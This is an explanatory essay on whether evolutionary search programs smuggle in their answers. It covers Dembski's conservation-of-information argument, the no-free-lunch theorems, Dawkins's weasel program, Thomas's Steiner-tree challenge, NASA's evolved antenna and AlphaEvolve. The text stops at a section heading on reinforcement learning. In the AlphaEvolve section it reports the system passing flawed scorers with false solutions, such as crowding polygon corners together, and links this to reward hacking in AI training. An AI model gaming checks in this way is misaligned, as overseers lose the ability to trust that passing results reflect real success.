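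In a reply to critics, quoted in *A peer-reviewed article that supports ID ... or something else (part 2)* (Felsenstein 2009), Dembski went much further and wrote that studying the information requirements of evolution "points to information sources beyond evolution and thus, indirectly, to a designer". The measure alone can't support that step, because a ratio of two probabilities is the same whether a programmer, a designer or the laws of physics made the search succeed. He needs a further argument that active information must itself come from an existing source of information.

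## Must every successful search be given its answer in advance?

Dembski's argument covers every search that beats guessing, in a computer or in nature. According to a summary of his work from Mind Matters (2025), he concludes that nothing can solve a complex problem unless it already has the necessary information or can get it from somewhere. If he is right, the weasel program is only the simplest case, where anyone can read the answer in the code. Evolution too would have had to draw on information about eyes and wings before it produced any.

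The argument draws on the no-free-lunch theorem, which compares search methods across all possible scoring functions, and on a later theorem that treats choosing a method as a search in itself. Dembski's best-informed critics accept the mathematics of both theorems but reject what he infers from them.

### All methods are equal on average

The no-free-lunch theorem comes from Wolpert and Macready's *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997), which assumes a finite set of candidates and a finite set of possible scores. A scoring function gives each candidate one of those scores, so n candidates and k scores allow kⁿ scoring functions. A search method is any rule for choosing the next candidate based on the candidates tried so far and their scores. Only new candidates count as tries.

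After m tries, the method has a record d, which lists the m scores in the order they came up. For any two methods a and b, and any record d,

Σ P(d | f, m, a) = Σ P(d | f, m, b)

Each sum runs over every scoring function f, and P is the chance that the method produces the record d on that function. Any measure of success that depends only on the record, such as the best score so far, therefore has the same average for every method.

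For example, three candidates, A, B and C, with two possible scores, 0 and 1, allow eight scoring functions. A fixed search tries A, then B, then C. An adaptive search also starts with A, but then tries B before C if A scores 1, and C before B if A scores 0.

| Scores of A, B and C | Record from the fixed search | Record from the adaptive search |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 000 | 000 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 001 | 010 |
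| 0, 1, 0 | 010 | 001 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 011 | 011 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 101 | 101 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 110 | 110 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 111 | 111 |

Both searches produce each of the eight possible records exactly once. If a search gets one point for every 1 in its first two tries, both searches total 8 points over the whole table. The adaptive search gets one point more than the other when only C scores 1, and one point less when only B does.

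This must happen with any method, because a complete record determines the scoring function. The first number is the score of the first candidate. That score determines which candidate the method tries next, so the second number can also be matched to its candidate, and so on to the end. Two different functions therefore can't give the same record, and there are as many possible records as functions, so each record occurs exactly once. A shorter record of m scores occurs kⁿ⁻ᵐ times, once for each way of filling in the remaining scores. Using a method that relies on random numbers is equivalent to picking a fixed method at random, so its average is the same too.

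Wolpert and Macready point out that, averaged over all possible scoring functions, a method that always moves to a worse candidate finds the best one as quickly as a method that always moves to a better one. For strings of 28 characters and scores from 0 to 28, the number of scoring functions has more than 10⁴⁰ digits, and the match count for Dawkins's phrase is one of these functions. Averaged over all of them, the weasel program is no better than a monkey typing at random. It is slightly worse if repeated strings count as tries, because it often makes exact copies.

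The theorem also holds when we average over every way of shuffling one set of scores among the candidates. The scrambled scorer, which has the right phrase in its code but gives no usable guidance, is a typical result of such a shuffle. Wolpert and Macready proved another version for scoring functions that change during the search, so the theorem can still apply when the environment changes.

### Searching for a search

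An engineer can reply that nobody faces all problems at once, so one should choose a method that suits the problem. In *The Search for a Search*, Dembski and Marks (2010) ask how hard it is to make that choice blindly.

They describe a search only by its results, as a list of the chances that it ends on each candidate. One of their examples is a grid of 16 squares with the target in the bottom right-hand corner. A blind guess succeeds one time in 16, which makes the problem worth 4 bits. Now suppose that one of two searches is in use. One picks evenly among the four squares of the right-hand column, and the other among the twelve squares of the bottom three rows. If each is equally likely to be the one in use, the chance of success is

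½ × ¼ + ½ × 1/12 = 1/6

The active information, or gain over guessing, is 1.41 bits. But if the target is in the bottom left-hand corner, the column search can never hit it. The chance falls to 1/24, which is worse than guessing, and the active information is −0.59 bits.

Dembski and Marks then consider every possible list of 16 chances that add up to 1, and treat them all as equally likely. The average search in this pool hits any given square one time in 16, exactly like a blind guess. With K candidates and a single target, the share of searches that succeed with a chance of at least q is

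(1 − q)^(K−1)

On the grid, about one search in 7 succeeds at least an eighth of the time, one in 75 at least a quarter of the time, and one in 32,768 at least half of the time.

In a 2013 paper with Ewert, they gave a looser bound that needs almost no calculation. As Felsenstein and English explain it, if a blind guess succeeds with probability p, then at most a fraction p/q of searches succeed with probability q or more. Suppose a share s of the searches did that well. Those searches alone would contribute at least s × q to the pool's average success. The average is p, so s can't exceed p/q.

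Suppose a blind guess succeeds with probability p and a search succeeds with probability q. The chance of blindly picking a search that good is at most p/q. In bits, that is a difficulty of at least log₂(q/p), which is the search's active information. Picking a search blindly and then running it is therefore no better, on average, than guessing. For the weasel phrase, the chance of blindly picking a search that nearly always succeeds is at most about 1 in 10⁴⁰, which is roughly the chance of guessing the phrase itself.

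Dembski's abstract for *The conservation of information* makes a slightly stronger claim, that the information needed to find a successful search is "always at least as large" as the information needed to complete the original one. This is true if "successful" means almost certain to succeed. But on the grid, one search in 7 at least doubles the chance of success, so such a search is easier to find than the target, which is one square in 16.

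### What a good search leaves unexplained

The second theorem does describe something real about the weasel program. In *The Displacement Fallacy*, Dembski (2025) points out that a scoring function like Dawkins's exists for each of the 27²⁸ possible phrases. Someone who picked one of these functions blindly and ran the program would almost certainly get a phrase in the end, but the chance that it would be METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL is still about 1 in 10⁴⁰. The program replaces the problem of finding the right string with the equally hard problem of choosing the right scoring function, which Dawkins solved by typing in the phrase.

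Dembski uses the term "displacement" for cases where someone moves a problem in this way and then treats it as solved. His example comes from a 2001 television interview with Eugenie Scott, then head of NCSE. She compared natural selection to a technician who stands behind the typing monkey and whites out every mistake. Dembski asks how the technician knows which letters are mistakes. That is a fair question. Her technician also works letter by letter, like partitioned search.

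Dembski extends the charge to Dawkins's later book *Climbing Mount Improbable*, which compares a complex organ to a summit with a gentle path up the back. He replies that the mountain might be sheer on all sides. He also asks how many of the possible mountains have a gentle path and, if this one does, why organisms should have been given it.

At most, this shows that selection is only part of an explanation. If selection built the eye, fitness must also have risen in small steps on the way to an eye, and a full account would explain why it did. That is correct, and a biologist can accept it without giving up anything.

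Dembski's argument needs more than this, because his theorem counts success only at a target that somebody has fixed beforehand. A weasel program with a blindly chosen target phrase is unlikely to produce the line from *Hamlet*, but it still climbs from gibberish to the highest possible score. Evolution is more like that case, since nobody specified the eye in advance. A critic can answer that functions that count matching letters are a tiny fraction of all scoring functions, and that a program given a scoring function at random would barely climb. This matters for living things only if their fitness is set by something like a random draw.

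### A world where neighbours score alike

Häggström, the mathematician who had objected to Dembski and Marks's uniform baseline, shows in *Intelligent Design and the NFL Theorems* (2005) that picking a scoring function at random, with every possible one equally likely, is the same as giving each candidate an independent random score. In the small case above, the eight functions are the eight possible results of tossing a coin for each of A, B and C. One candidate's score then carries no information about any other's, so no method can learn from its record. He calls the theorem correct but banal, and puts its potential for yielding anything interesting about evolution at "realistically speaking, zero".

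Real fitness is nothing like this white-noise surface, since human babies carry several dozen new mutations each and most of them are healthy.

A little regularity is enough to break the tie between the two searches. Suppose that A, B and C stand in a row and that B never differs from both of its neighbours. This rules out the functions 0, 1, 0 and 1, 0, 1. Over the remaining six, the fixed search scores a total of 6 points in its first two tries, as does any other fixed order, and the adaptive search scores 7. The adaptive search was not told which candidates score 1. It does better because it stays near a good candidate and moves away from a bad one, which helps when neighbours tend to agree.

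A search can beat guessing without having its answer in advance. It needs a rule that suits the kind of world it is in, and it gets the rest of the information it needs from the scores as it runs. The rule can be very general. The weasel program's copying, mutation and selection work just as well with a different phrase in the scoring function, because they rely only on small changes to a string making small changes to its score.

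Regularity of the wrong kind would not help. If the two excluded functions were the only ones possible, the adaptive search would earn 1 point and the fixed search 2. Wolpert and Macready stress that the existence of structure in a problem is no reason to prefer a particular method, since the method has to fit that structure. Their warning applies to a person who has to justify a choice of method. A population of mice needs only a fit between method and structure, though one can still ask why that fit exists.

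Richard Wein, a critic with a degree in statistics, had given part of the answer in *Response? What Response?* (2002), a reply to Dembski. He argues that fitness depends on rules, including the laws of nature, and that rules produce patterns. The alternative to design was therefore never a random draw from every mathematically possible set of scores. He admits that some patterns are useless for evolution. For example, changing single letters rarely turns one good English sentence into another, because of the rules that give sentences their meaning.

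Dembski had asked Wein why nature has the smooth kind of fitness that Darwin's theory needs. Wein replies that some of the conditions for evolution, including the genetic code, have themselves evolved. He argues that the rest of the question belongs to the older fine-tuning argument, that the laws of physics suit life too well to be an accident. Dembski would have to show that evolution needs more fine-tuning than people already claim, and the no-free-lunch theorem can't be used to show that.

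### What reproduction and physics supply

Felsenstein and English accept the 2013 theorem and ask what its pool of searches contains. Felsenstein first thought the theorem averaged over all fitness surfaces, but he found that the pool also includes processes that ignore fitness and others that search for the least fit organisms. In the theorem, a search combines a method with a scoring function, so the same evolving population counts as two searches if it lives in two environments.

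To show how unusual an evolving population is among the searches in the pool, they use the climber from their simulation, which moves to the fittest of a DNA sequence's 3,000 one-letter neighbours. The target is the fittest sequence of all. On any fitness surface, however rough, the climber will be at the target after one step if it starts there or at any of the target's 3,000 neighbours, so its chance of success is about 3,001 times that of a single guess. By the formula from Dembski and Marks's 2010 paper, only about one search in 10¹³⁰³ does as well, so almost no search in the pool behaves like an organism that reproduces and has a fitness.

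Felsenstein and English conclude that reproduction with differences in fitness already beats blind search, even if no designer arranged the surface. This overstates the climber's advantage, because it tests 3,001 sequences to take its one step, and a blind search that tested 3,001 sequences and kept the best would have the same chance of success. The no-free-lunch theorem guarantees this tie on a completely random surface. Their example does show that active information can appear without anyone putting it in, since the measure compares the climber with a single guess.

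The search succeeds mainly because the surface is smooth. Felsenstein and English calculate that on the smoothest surface, 49 steps are enough to reach the target from about 1.2 × 10¹⁰⁷ starting points. The climber tests at most about 147,000 sequences on the way, and testing that many would improve a blind search's chances only by a factor of about 147,000. Felsenstein and English trace smoothness to ordinary physics, as Felsenstein had done earlier. In real organisms, two harmful mutations usually do more harm than one, whereas on a random surface their combined effect could be anything.

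Ewert replied on the Discovery Institute's blog that his critics had not disputed any of the theorems. He argued that a process biased towards producing birds is at least as improbable as birds, so Darwin's theory only moves the improbability from the bird to the process. He wrote that selection, replication and mutation also need a suitable fitness landscape, and that a biologist has to appeal to "something beyond Darwinism, such as laws or self-organization" to get one.

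In *Why ID Advocates Downplay Our Disagreement With Them*, Felsenstein (2015) agrees about the theorems and says that the dispute has always been about what follows from them. He suggests that the laws Ewert asks for may be the laws of physics, and that the self-organization may be reproduction, which every organism already does. He also quotes Marks, who accepts that each source of information may come from a deeper evolutionary process, with no break in physical causes. Marks still infers an "ultimate information source", which he identifies with a designer.

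The argument is now about why the universe has the laws it has. Felsenstein and English think this is a question for cosmologists, and they are right that it doesn't affect evolutionary biology. Calling the actual laws improbable requires some way of assigning probabilities to possible laws. The theorems don't provide one, because they start from an assumed probability distribution over searches, uniform or otherwise. Ewert does have a point about particular organs. A generally smooth surface doesn't guarantee a path to a bird, and only evidence about birds and their ancestors can show that there was one.

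### The same theorems in machine learning

A commenter on the Peaceful Science forum, in *Evaluating the 2026 Bio-Complexity papers*, dismisses Dembski's principle as "ignored outside ID" (intelligent design), which is nearly right. One exception is George Montañez's work in machine-learning theory, although he also co-authored the Hamming oracle paper with Dembski and Marks.

In *Decomposable Probability-of-Success Metrics in Algorithmic Search*, a 2020 conference paper with Montañez as last author, Sam, Williams and colleagues treat learning as a search. Fitting a curve to data, for instance, is a search through possible curves. Each problem has a set of candidates, a target set and an "information resource", such as a body of data or a scoring function, that evaluates the candidates. They prove a no-free-lunch theorem for this setting. They also prove that, with the information resource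 fixed, any one method has an advantage of b bits or more over random sampling on at most a fraction 2⁻ᵇ of all possible target sets, for b of at least 3. A method can therefore have an advantage of 10 bits or more on at most one target set in 1,024.

Their everyday example is a driver looking for a parking space. If the spaces furthest from the entrance are usually free, a driver who tries those first will tend to do better than one who picks at random. This bias is useful even though the driver doesn't know which space is free today, but it would be a handicap in a car park where the far end fills up first.

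Sam and colleagues credit Dembski and Marks with measuring how much such prior knowledge contributes, and draw no conclusion about its ultimate source. The practical lesson is that no learning method is good at everything. Wolpert and Macready had drawn a similar lesson from the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities. Years of research have produced methods that suit the maps people care about, and a method can suit those maps without containing the shortest route for a new one.

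### Created, moved or copied?

Much of the disagreement about whether selection "creates information" arises because the phrase has two meanings. It can mean that selection produces information from nothing, or that selection gives a genome information it did not have before.

In an interview that Felsenstein quotes, Dembski says that Darwinian processes "at best shuffle around existing information". In *Nature's Missing Law of Information*, he announces a monograph that presents this claim as a law of nature. He compares the law to the second law of thermodynamics because both state what can't happen. *Applying Information Conservation to Biological Origins* (2026), from the podcast ID The Future, repeats the claim that a search redistributes information from existing sources.

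Dembski's opponents mostly say that the information comes from the environment. Dawkins describes natural selection as feeding the gene pool information about how to survive in the places where earlier generations lived. He says mutation adds uncertainty and selection removes it. Felsenstein's example of a gene position that gains 2 bits works the same way. Neither account requires information to come from nothing, so on this point the two men disagree with Dembski less than the slogans suggest. Dembski also says that the information in the environment must have come from an intelligence, which Dawkins and Felsenstein see no reason to believe.

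The word "conservation" also makes information sound like something that must leave one place to enter another. Dembski compares it to money in the abstract for *The conservation of information*, and to a pea that a trickster moves between cups in *The Displacement Fallacy*. But when a population of mice on dark rock evolves dark fur, the rock doesn't get paler, and any number of other species can evolve to match it. Selection copies information about the rock's color into genomes without removing it from the rock, so the information in genomes can keep growing without depleting information elsewhere. However, selection can't make a genome reflect a feature of the environment that never affected, even indirectly, which organisms survived and bred.

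The comparison with the second law is also weak because the amount of information in a search depends on which outcomes somebody counts as the target and which kind of guessing serves as the baseline. Physicists can measure the entropy of a gas without assigning the gas a purpose.

Dembski's monograph opens with a claim that is easier to check, that the output of evolutionary programs "always needed first to be programmed into them". A reply on the Peaceful Science forum, *Biocomplexity article by William Dembski scores 2*, says this is untrue and describes an earlier argument with Sal Cordova, an advocate of intelligent design. Cordova had insisted that a program only gave back what its author had put into it. According to the reply, Cordova then failed to find the solution that the program had found.

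## Can selection find an answer that nobody has written down?

In 2001, the physicist Thomas wrote a program that looks for the shortest network of lines joining a set of points. He wrote it to answer the charge that such programs always have the solution built in. He could score any network by adding up the lengths of its lines, without knowing which network was the shortest. Cordova could not match the program, as Thomas later recounted in Skeptical Inquirer.

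This is scoring by test, in which a candidate's score depends on how well it performs or whether it passes a check. The weasel program uses scoring by comparison, in which the score depends on how closely a candidate matches a stored answer. One way to tell them apart is to change the problem. Dawkins would have to type in the new phrase, which is itself the answer, while Thomas would only have to type in the new points to be joined.

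Dawkins's biomorph program, in which he chose the parents by eye, had already produced shapes he had not planned. He expected its rule for drawing branching lines to make trees. When something faintly like an insect appeared, he was astonished, and began to breed from whichever figure looked most like one. From then on he was arguably scoring figures by comparing them with an insect, though it was stored in his memory instead of the code. But he had not known beforehand that the drawing rule could make insects.

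In *Climbing Mount Improbable*, Dawkins described a program that selects without a person judging by eye. NetSpinner, by Peter Fuchs and Thiemo Krink, simulates spiders whose genes control how they lay their threads. It throws simulated flies at random at each web and scores the web by the flies caught, minus a penalty for the silk used. Selection improved the webs although the scoring rule did not specify what a good web looks like. However, the programmers had modelled the building rules on real spiders, so even the first generation made crude webs.

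### The shortest network

Suppose four points stand at the corners of a square with sides of 100 units. Joining them along three of the sides takes 300 units of line, and joining them along the two diagonals takes 283. The shortest network, called a Steiner tree, is shaped like a bow tie. It adds two junctions inside the square and takes 273 units. Each extra point multiplies the number of ways to place and connect the junctions.

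Thomas began with five fixed points. In *Target?*, his 2006 post on The Panda's Thumb, each candidate network is a string of 62 characters. The first two digits set the number of added junctions, from none to four, and the next 24 give their positions. The last 36 characters, each true or false, record whether each pair of the nine possible points is connected. This allows about 7 × 10³⁴ strings. The score is the total length of the lines, or 100,000 if the network leaves out any of the five fixed points. About 2,000 strings breed for a few hundred generations, mutating and swapping sections, and those with lower scores are more likely to become parents.

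Hundreds of runs produced only a dozen or so shapes. The shortest possible network, 1,212 units long, appeared in about one run in 200. Thomas named the others MacGyvers, after a television hero who escapes danger with whatever is at hand. One of them, only five units longer than the best, appeared in 9% of runs.

He took the low success rate as evidence that his code did not specify the answer. That argument is weak, because a weasel program with too few offspring also fails, even though its code contains the phrase. He had better evidence from an experiment in which he supplied an answer by putting a ready-made network of 1,403 units, which he called the Doggie, into the first generation. It did well against random rivals, but shorter networks drove it to extinction after about a dozen generations. When he rewarded length instead of shortness, or ignored length, compact networks did not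 appear.

Thomas's public challenge came from his own mistake. He arranged six points in two rows of three and expected the shortest network connecting them to be two bow ties side by side, 1,839 units long. An overnight batch of 300 runs found much shorter networks. In the best one, the bow ties tilt and share a crooked line down the middle. Cordova had said that the scoring function gave the answer away, so on 14 August 2006 Thomas published the problem, with his code available, and gave readers a week to solve it.

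Cordova worked with geometry, as most of the other contestants did, rather than extracting the answer from the code. He at first proposed the same double bow tie. The Panda's Thumb's *Design Challenge Results* (2006) gives the length of his final network as 1,596.3 units, 0.6% longer than the true minimum of 1,586.53. In his later article, Thomas counted fifteen people who had found the right shape. Another contestant, Julian Onions, found it with his own genetic algorithm.

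Thomas announced the result under the slogan "Evolution is Smarter than You Are", which is hard to defend when fifteen people solved the problem in a week. His own first guess was also poor, since joining the six points along the lines of the grid takes only 1,700 units. But the challenge did show that having the scoring function is very different from having the answer, because Cordova had the function and never found the answer.

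NMSR, the New Mexico sceptics' group that Thomas leads, argues that a program's ability to surprise its author should "conclusively disprove" the claim that the program was fed the answer. Surprise doesn't quite prove that, because an answer can follow from the inputs and still surprise the person who supplied them. The product of two large numbers follows from the numbers, and the shortest network follows from the positions of the points and the meaning of "shortest". The surprise does show that nobody had to know the network before the program found it, which is enough to distinguish this program from Dawkins's.

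Ten years later, Thomas ran his program on six points chosen by a critic, Ewert, who had published a picture of them joined by what he labelled a Steiner tree. Thomas reported in a second post, *Target?* (2016), that the program found a network 132 units (about 8%) shorter. He did not have to change the scoring function.

### Comparisons in disguise

During the 2006 argument, Cordova wrote a genetic algorithm that added up the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000. He said that it was no more theatrical than Thomas's program and that it did not store the solution anywhere. Thomas took the code apart and found that it evolved towards one fixed list, the numbers from 251 to 750. The program then added up the list and doubled the total, which gives 500,500. That number does not appear in the target, but the program could not have reached any other. Searching the code for the final answer would therefore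 not reveal that it was fixed in advance.

A recent model of the origin of life has a similar problem, though its author is on the other side of the argument. *How Information Evolves* (Adler 2026) simulates letters that join into longer patterns. Patterns that last longer become more common, so they take part in more combinations. Adler describes this as evolution without "predefined fitness functions", and the program does lack a separate step that scores and selects. But in the runs with letters, he entered the lifetimes by hand in a table, which gives the pattern ABCABA 100 generations, four shorter patterns 30 or 50, and everything else one. ABCABA came to dominate the population, and the table had specified that winner as explicitly as Dawkins's code does. In real chemistry, the laws of physics would set the lifetimes, and nobody would need to know beforehand which molecule lasts longest.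 Adler's chemical simulations are closer to this because they estimate stability with a general rule.

### An antenna for three satellites

Engineers cannot score candidate designs by comparing them with a finished part that does not exist yet. Linden, Hornby and colleagues evolved an antenna for the three small satellites of NASA's Space Technology 5 mission, launched in 2006. Their scoring function used a simulator to calculate how strongly each candidate would transmit and receive in different directions, sampled every five degrees, and how much power would reflect back at the connection. It then combined these results into one number. The function contained the mission's requirements but no design that met them.

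The engineers did fix a good deal in advance. They chose a wire antenna with four identical arms, so the program designed one arm and made three rotated copies. Each candidate was a list of building instructions, such as adding a wire of a given length or turning by a given angle. All the wires had the same thickness, and the first piece was always 0.4 centimetres long.

The evolved antenna had an odd, organic-looking shape that the team thought an expert would be unlikely to draw. A contractor had already designed an antenna for the mission by conventional means. Each satellite carries two antennas. On a mock-up of the satellite, two of the contractor's antennas reached 38% efficiency, one of each kind reached 80%, and two evolved antennas reached 93%. The team was comparing its own work with a rival's, but its antennas also had to pass physical tests before NASA would fly one. The satellites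 launched on 22 March 2006, carrying the first computer-evolved hardware in space.

Ewert and his co-authors also call simulations like this one "oracles" in their paper on the Hamming oracle, as Thomas pointed out in *“War of the Weasels” article in new Skeptical Inquirer*. But a Hamming oracle has the phrase stored in it, whereas an antenna simulator uses the physics of radio waves to calculate how any wire will behave, and would give the same answers if nobody had ever thought of a good antenna.

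### Imitation Dickens

David Bailey, a mathematician at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, tried to improve on the weasel program by evolving English text without a target sentence. His scorer, described in *Can An Evolutionary Process Create English Text?* (Bailey 2008), contained the whole of *Great Expectations*. For each position in a 64-character candidate, the program found the longest stretch starting there, up to 16 characters, that also occurred in the novel. The candidate's score was the sum of those lengths.

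Bailey bred 1,024 random strings for 10,000 generations, kept the best one, and repeated the process 24,576 times. Much of the output was nearly English, such as "i felt as if he were a surgeon or a dentistrate in the table". He mixed ten computer-made lines with ten real ones and asked college students to tell them apart. In 66 sets of answers, they were right about 61% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. None of the computer-made lines matched any passage in the novel, and some contained words that Dickens had not used there, including "baroness" and "traitors".

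This is a mixed case, because the scorer has no stored answer for the whole line but compares every part of it with a stored book. By Bailey's rule, a passage copied from *Great Expectations* would match at every position and score about 904. The best line he printed scored 862. The program's output is therefore original partly because it falls short of the score a copied passage would get. The double weasel had a related fault, because a mixture could also satisfy its piecemeal rule without making sense. Bailey noticed that the program sometimes found the correct spelling of a word and then lost it, because the correction did not raise the score.

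He also compared file sizes to try to show that the program had produced something new. The output compressed to 541,297 bytes, and the novel and the program together compressed to 369,038. But a program that printed random letters would do even better on this measure, because random text is harder to compress than English. The quiz is better evidence. It shows that a scorer can produce passable sentences it does not contain, provided it contains a great deal of material like them.

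### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, a system Google DeepMind announced in 2025, evolves computer programs. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, produces the mutations by rewriting some of the better programs in the population. A scoring function then runs each new version and gives it a number.

One of AlphaEvolve's best-known results concerns multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. The school method for two 4 × 4 matrices uses 64 multiplications of single numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains that applying his method twice reduces the 4 × 4 case to 49. *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that a search program evolved by the system found a procedure with 48 for matrices of complex numbers, the first improvement in this setting in 56 years. Mathematicians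 soon produced a version that does not need complex numbers, in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025).

The saving of one multiplication in 49 grows when the procedure is nested inside itself. For matrices with a million rows, it would save nearly a fifth of the multiplications that Strassen's method needs. The scorer could check a procedure's product against the known correct one and count the multiplications. It could not have been given a procedure with 48 multiplications for comparison, because nobody had one.

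In November, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) ran a much broader trial, described in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, using AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. Most involved finding an object with some measurable property, such as a dense packing. By Quanta Magazine's count in *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known result in 23 cases, equalled it in 36 and fell short in eight. Gómez-Serrano thought an expert could have obtained any one of the results in a few months. The team, who were not experts in many of the fields, got comparable results in a day or two each.

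For most of these problems, the system bred programs that search for the objects, rather than the objects themselves. It gave each program a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, and scored it by the best object it found. This is a search for a search, which Dembski and Marks's theorem treats as a blind draw. It need not be blind here, because one search program can be slightly better than another, and the score reflects the difference.

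The form of the score mattered as much as it does in the weasel program. One problem is to find cylinders that all touch one another. The obvious score, the number of cylinders that touch, gives no credit for a near miss. The team got better results, faster, from a score based on the distances between the cylinders.

The scorers also had loopholes. Some problems require a quantity to stay positive everywhere, but a program can check only finitely many points, so a candidate can pass by being positive at those points and negative between them. Terence Tao, who co-wrote the paper, gave another example in a blog post, *math discovery at scale*. The team wanted a polygon in which every corner has four other corners at the same distance from it. The first scorer accepted distances that were equal to within a tiny error, and AlphaEvolve met the condition by crowding many corners into almost the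 same spot. Tao and his colleagues had to write stricter scorers to rule out such false solutions.

The weasel program cannot produce a cheat like this, because only the target phrase scores 28. When a test does the scoring instead, anything that passes counts, so selection may find an answer that no one had thought of or one that no one would have accepted. Flawed rewards cause similar trouble in training AI systems.

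### A proof that the checker did not have

Mathematicians can close most loopholes by asking for a proof and having a computer check it. Lean, a widely used proof checker, takes a precise statement and a proposed proof, and verifies that every step follows from the rules of logic and results it has already accepted. It can do this without having its own copy of the proof to compare against or being told that the statement is true.

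Georgiev and colleagues used Lean on a version of the Kakeya problem. The setting is a finite grid of points, p along each side, where p is a prime number and lines that leave one side of the grid re-enter at the other. The task is to choose as few points as possible while still including a whole line in every direction. The team scored AlphaEvolve's constructions by their average size, relative to the grid, for many large values of p. In three dimensions, one of them uses

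p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

points whenever p leaves a remainder of 1 on division by 4. With p = 13, that is 697 of the 2,197 points in the grid. The formula slightly improves on the best earlier result, which had left the last part of the expression vague.

Good scores for many primes do not prove that a construction works for all of them. A second AI system, Deep Think, therefore worked out formulas and proofs for the sizes of the sets. A third system, AlphaProof, translated one of the proofs into Lean, which accepted it. Lean's library already had to include every earlier result that the proof relied on, but the proof itself was new. The argument in four dimensions was too difficult for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians checked it by hand.

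Lean could not have guided the whole search alone, because it gives no partial credit. AlphaEvolve used a graded score to find a promising construction, and Lean then checked whether the argument about it was sound. Lean checks a proof only against the statement as written, so a correct proof of the wrong statement will pass.

### What the designer still chose

Dembski and his colleagues extend the charge of smuggling to every serious computer search, as in the abstract Dembski (2010) posted in *New Peer-Reviewed Pro-ID Paper in BIO-COMPLEXITY*. Even when nobody stores an answer, a person chooses the test, what candidates consist of, and how they vary.

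John Bracht, who later worked with Dembski, made the first part of this case after hearing Thomas lecture in 2001. He argued that the program "has been told precisely what to do", because it rewards the same thing it is meant to find, short networks that connect all the points. Dembski wrote of some earlier evolved antennas that the scoring function "readily supplies" the specified complexity that seems to arise without being put in. Bracht added that Thomas had designed the strings to describe only networks, which meant that much of the work was done before the program ran.

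Ewert, Dembski and Marks made the objection in detail in 2012. According to the abstract in Uncommon Descent's *Memo to physicist David Thomas*, Thomas helped his program by restricting the networks it could consider, strengthening selection, and arranging the strings so that swapping sections was more likely to help. Thomas had challenged his critics to show him the lines of code that contained the answer. They pointed to lines that gave every network in the first generation at least two added junctions.

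Those lines do not contain the answer. The best five-point network has three junctions, and the second most common result in Thomas's runs had none. Thomas replied that a related feature, which started the junctions near the centre, was only in a slow early version, and that he had removed it from a faster one because it was unnecessary. But the general complaint is correct, because Thomas's strings could describe only networks, just as NASA's could describe only bent wires. A program that had to discover the idea of a wire would have taken far longer.

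The complaint is stronger against AlphaEvolve. Its language model was trained on a vast amount of human writing, and a user can add advice. Georgiev and colleagues found that the system always did much better when an expert on the problem used it. They think it is good at finding the right combination of standard ideas, but probably the wrong tool for a problem that needs a deep new idea. So much knowledge goes into each mutation that AlphaEvolve is poor evidence for what blind variation can do.

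None of this means that the designers knew the answers. NASA's managers knew what their antenna had to do, but they still had to hire a contractor to design it, which would have been unnecessary if the requirements had contained the design. A commenter at Uncommon Descent suggested that a program can hold its solution as an algorithm, without the actual shape. That is true of Cordova's list of numbers. But if it were true of every test, anyone who could measure a road would already know the shortest route between all the towns on a map. The objection that the target contains the answer, which is accurate for Dawkins's typed-in phrase, would then apply to every clearly stated problem, including those that people solve.

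Critics are right that a person wrote each of these tests, so the programs cannot show that nature supplies suitable ones. They are also right that the test determines what counts as success. For example, the first antenna that NASA's engineers evolved met all the mission's requirements. Then the planned orbit changed, and the satellites needed a signal straight overhead, where the first antenna, with its four matching arms, sent almost none. The engineers had to change the shape they allowed and rewrite the scoring function, and they evolved a different antenna within a month.

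## When an AI system is trained on a fixed reward, where does the answer come from?

AI companies also train language models with scoring functions. In reinforcement learning, a program scores a model's answers and changes the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. If the scorer is an automatic check, such as an answer key or a set of tests for code, researchers call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The models often become much better at mathematics and programming. An objection similar to the one against Dawkins applies here, since the model may have had the skill before this training began.

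### How the training works

The process usually starts with a base model, a neural network that has learned to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast amount of human text. Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. A common recipe, group relative policy optimization, then repeats these steps:

1. Give the model a problem, such as a question from a mathematics contest.
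2. Have it write several answers, say eight. They differ because the model picks each token partly at random.
3. Score each answer 1 if the final result is right and 0 if it is wrong.
4. Subtract the group's average score from each score, and divide by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the scores vary.
5. Adjust the weights slightly, so that answers with a positive number from step 4 become more likely and answers with a negative number become less likely.
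6. Discard the answers and go on to another problem.

If two of the eight answers are right, step 4 gives each right answer +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every answer gets zero. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model then learns nothing from the reward, so the hardest problems contribute least.

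| | Weasel program | Reinforcement learning on a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Random characters | A model trained on human text |
| New candidates | Copies with random errors | Answers sampled from the model |
| Score | Number of matching characters | Usually right or wrong |
| What carries over | The best string | The adjusted weights |
| Success | Reaching the stored phrase | Solving problems left out of training |

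The fourth row matters most because the weasel program scores strings and keeps a string, while reinforcement learning scores answers but keeps weights. Training therefore builds up a tendency to write certain kinds of answer, which can help with new problems whose answers were never in the scorer. In mathematics, the scorer compares the final result with a stored answer but accepts any reasoning that leads there. In programming, it tests the code by running it.

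The language model also starts with a much better chance of success than Dawkins's monkey. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested a small base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 120 problems from the AIME, a demanding American school contest, and it solved 10% of them on the first try. The monkey's chance of typing Dawkins's phrase is about 1 in 10⁴⁰.

A trained model's behaviour comes mainly from the starting model, the reward and the tasks. Chance also contributes, because the model samples its answers at random. Several experiments have changed one of these sources while holding the others fixed.

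### What a pass-or-fail reward can supply

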